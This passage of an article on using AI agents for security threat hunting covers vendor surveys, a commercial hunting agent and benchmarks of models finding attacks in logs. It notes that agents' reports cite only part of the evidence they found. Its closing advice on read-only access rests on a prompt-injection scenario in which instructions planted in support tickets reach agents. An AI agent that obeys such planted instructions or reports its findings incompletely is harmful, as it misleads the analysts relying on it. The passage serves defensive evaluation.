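Surveys by other vendors are also inconsistent. In a Proofpoint (2026) survey of more than 1,400 security professionals, only a third said they were fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI or agents. In the IRONSCALES survey, 84% were confident they could identify an AI-driven incident. A company would learn more about its own readiness from one staged test than from these surveys.

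Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies struggle because they lack a good inventory of their agents. Her advice, which doesn't require buying her company's product, is to list every agent and assign each one an owner, who should help define what is normal.

### Can an AI agent run the hunt?

Vendors offer to automate much of this work. Help Net Security's *Dropzone AI turns threat hunting into a routine SOC operation* describes an agent with more than 270 packs of prepared hunts. Dropzone says that one manual hunt can take 10 to 20 hours, while its agent completes a pack of five to ten hunts in one to two hours. Dropzone doesn't say how many intrusions the agent finds or misses. Custom hypotheses were still a planned feature at launch, so a team could not yet have given the agent the hypothesis about the support tickets.

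In a commentary for SC Media, Naglieri proposes giving each hunting agent a written scope. The scope would describe the threat, explain how to tell risky activity from routine activity, and list what the agent should look up before reaching a conclusion.

No independent test of these commercial products is available, but researchers have tested general-purpose models on similar tasks. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, asking them to find the malicious events without hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every attacker tactic, and none did. Simbian (2026), the company behind the benchmark, announced that the same model had detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence, but the two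 figures apparently measure different things. Simbian sells security automation, so it benefits commercially when unmodified models perform poorly.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models, giving each agent three leads, only one of which came from the attack. Across 11 models and several sets of logs, the agents retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the attack actions provable from the logs, but the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3%, compared with 16.4% from simply looking up the three leads. The newest models can take an investigation well beyond its starting point, but an analyst who reads only the report may miss much of what they found. The score also doesn't fall when a report wrongly labels innocent activity as part of the attack, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate.

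Models do better on guided questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 31 questions from a public investigation exercise, and supplied context from earlier questions for 23 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. This score overstates its ability, because the exercise dates from 2017 and models could answer some of the questions without seeing the logs. Doubling the budget for another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

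The tests used different models and data, so guidance may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is still a good reason for a person to write the hypothesis. Aqsa Taylor of the vendor Exaforce gives another reason in Help Net Security's *What vibe hunting gets right about AI threat hunting*. Colleagues can criticise and refine an explicit hypothesis more easily than one that stays implicit while an AI looks for odd patterns. In her view, the AI is steering the hunt once analysts can't explain in their own words why they are following a lead. Another warning sign is that senior analysts repeat the hunts by hand because they don't trust the results.

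According to SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026), 63% of security practitioners saw significant shortcomings in AI for threat detection and response, up from 45% the year before. This finding is more credible because it doesn't help the survey's sponsors, which sell AI and security products.

A team can test a hunting agent by giving it the October hypothesis and logs that contain several staged attacks, then counting how many attacks it finds and how many innocent sessions it reports, and checking whether the records it cites support its conclusions. The hunting agent should have read-only access and no way to send data outside the company, because it will read the same planted instructions that the support agent read.
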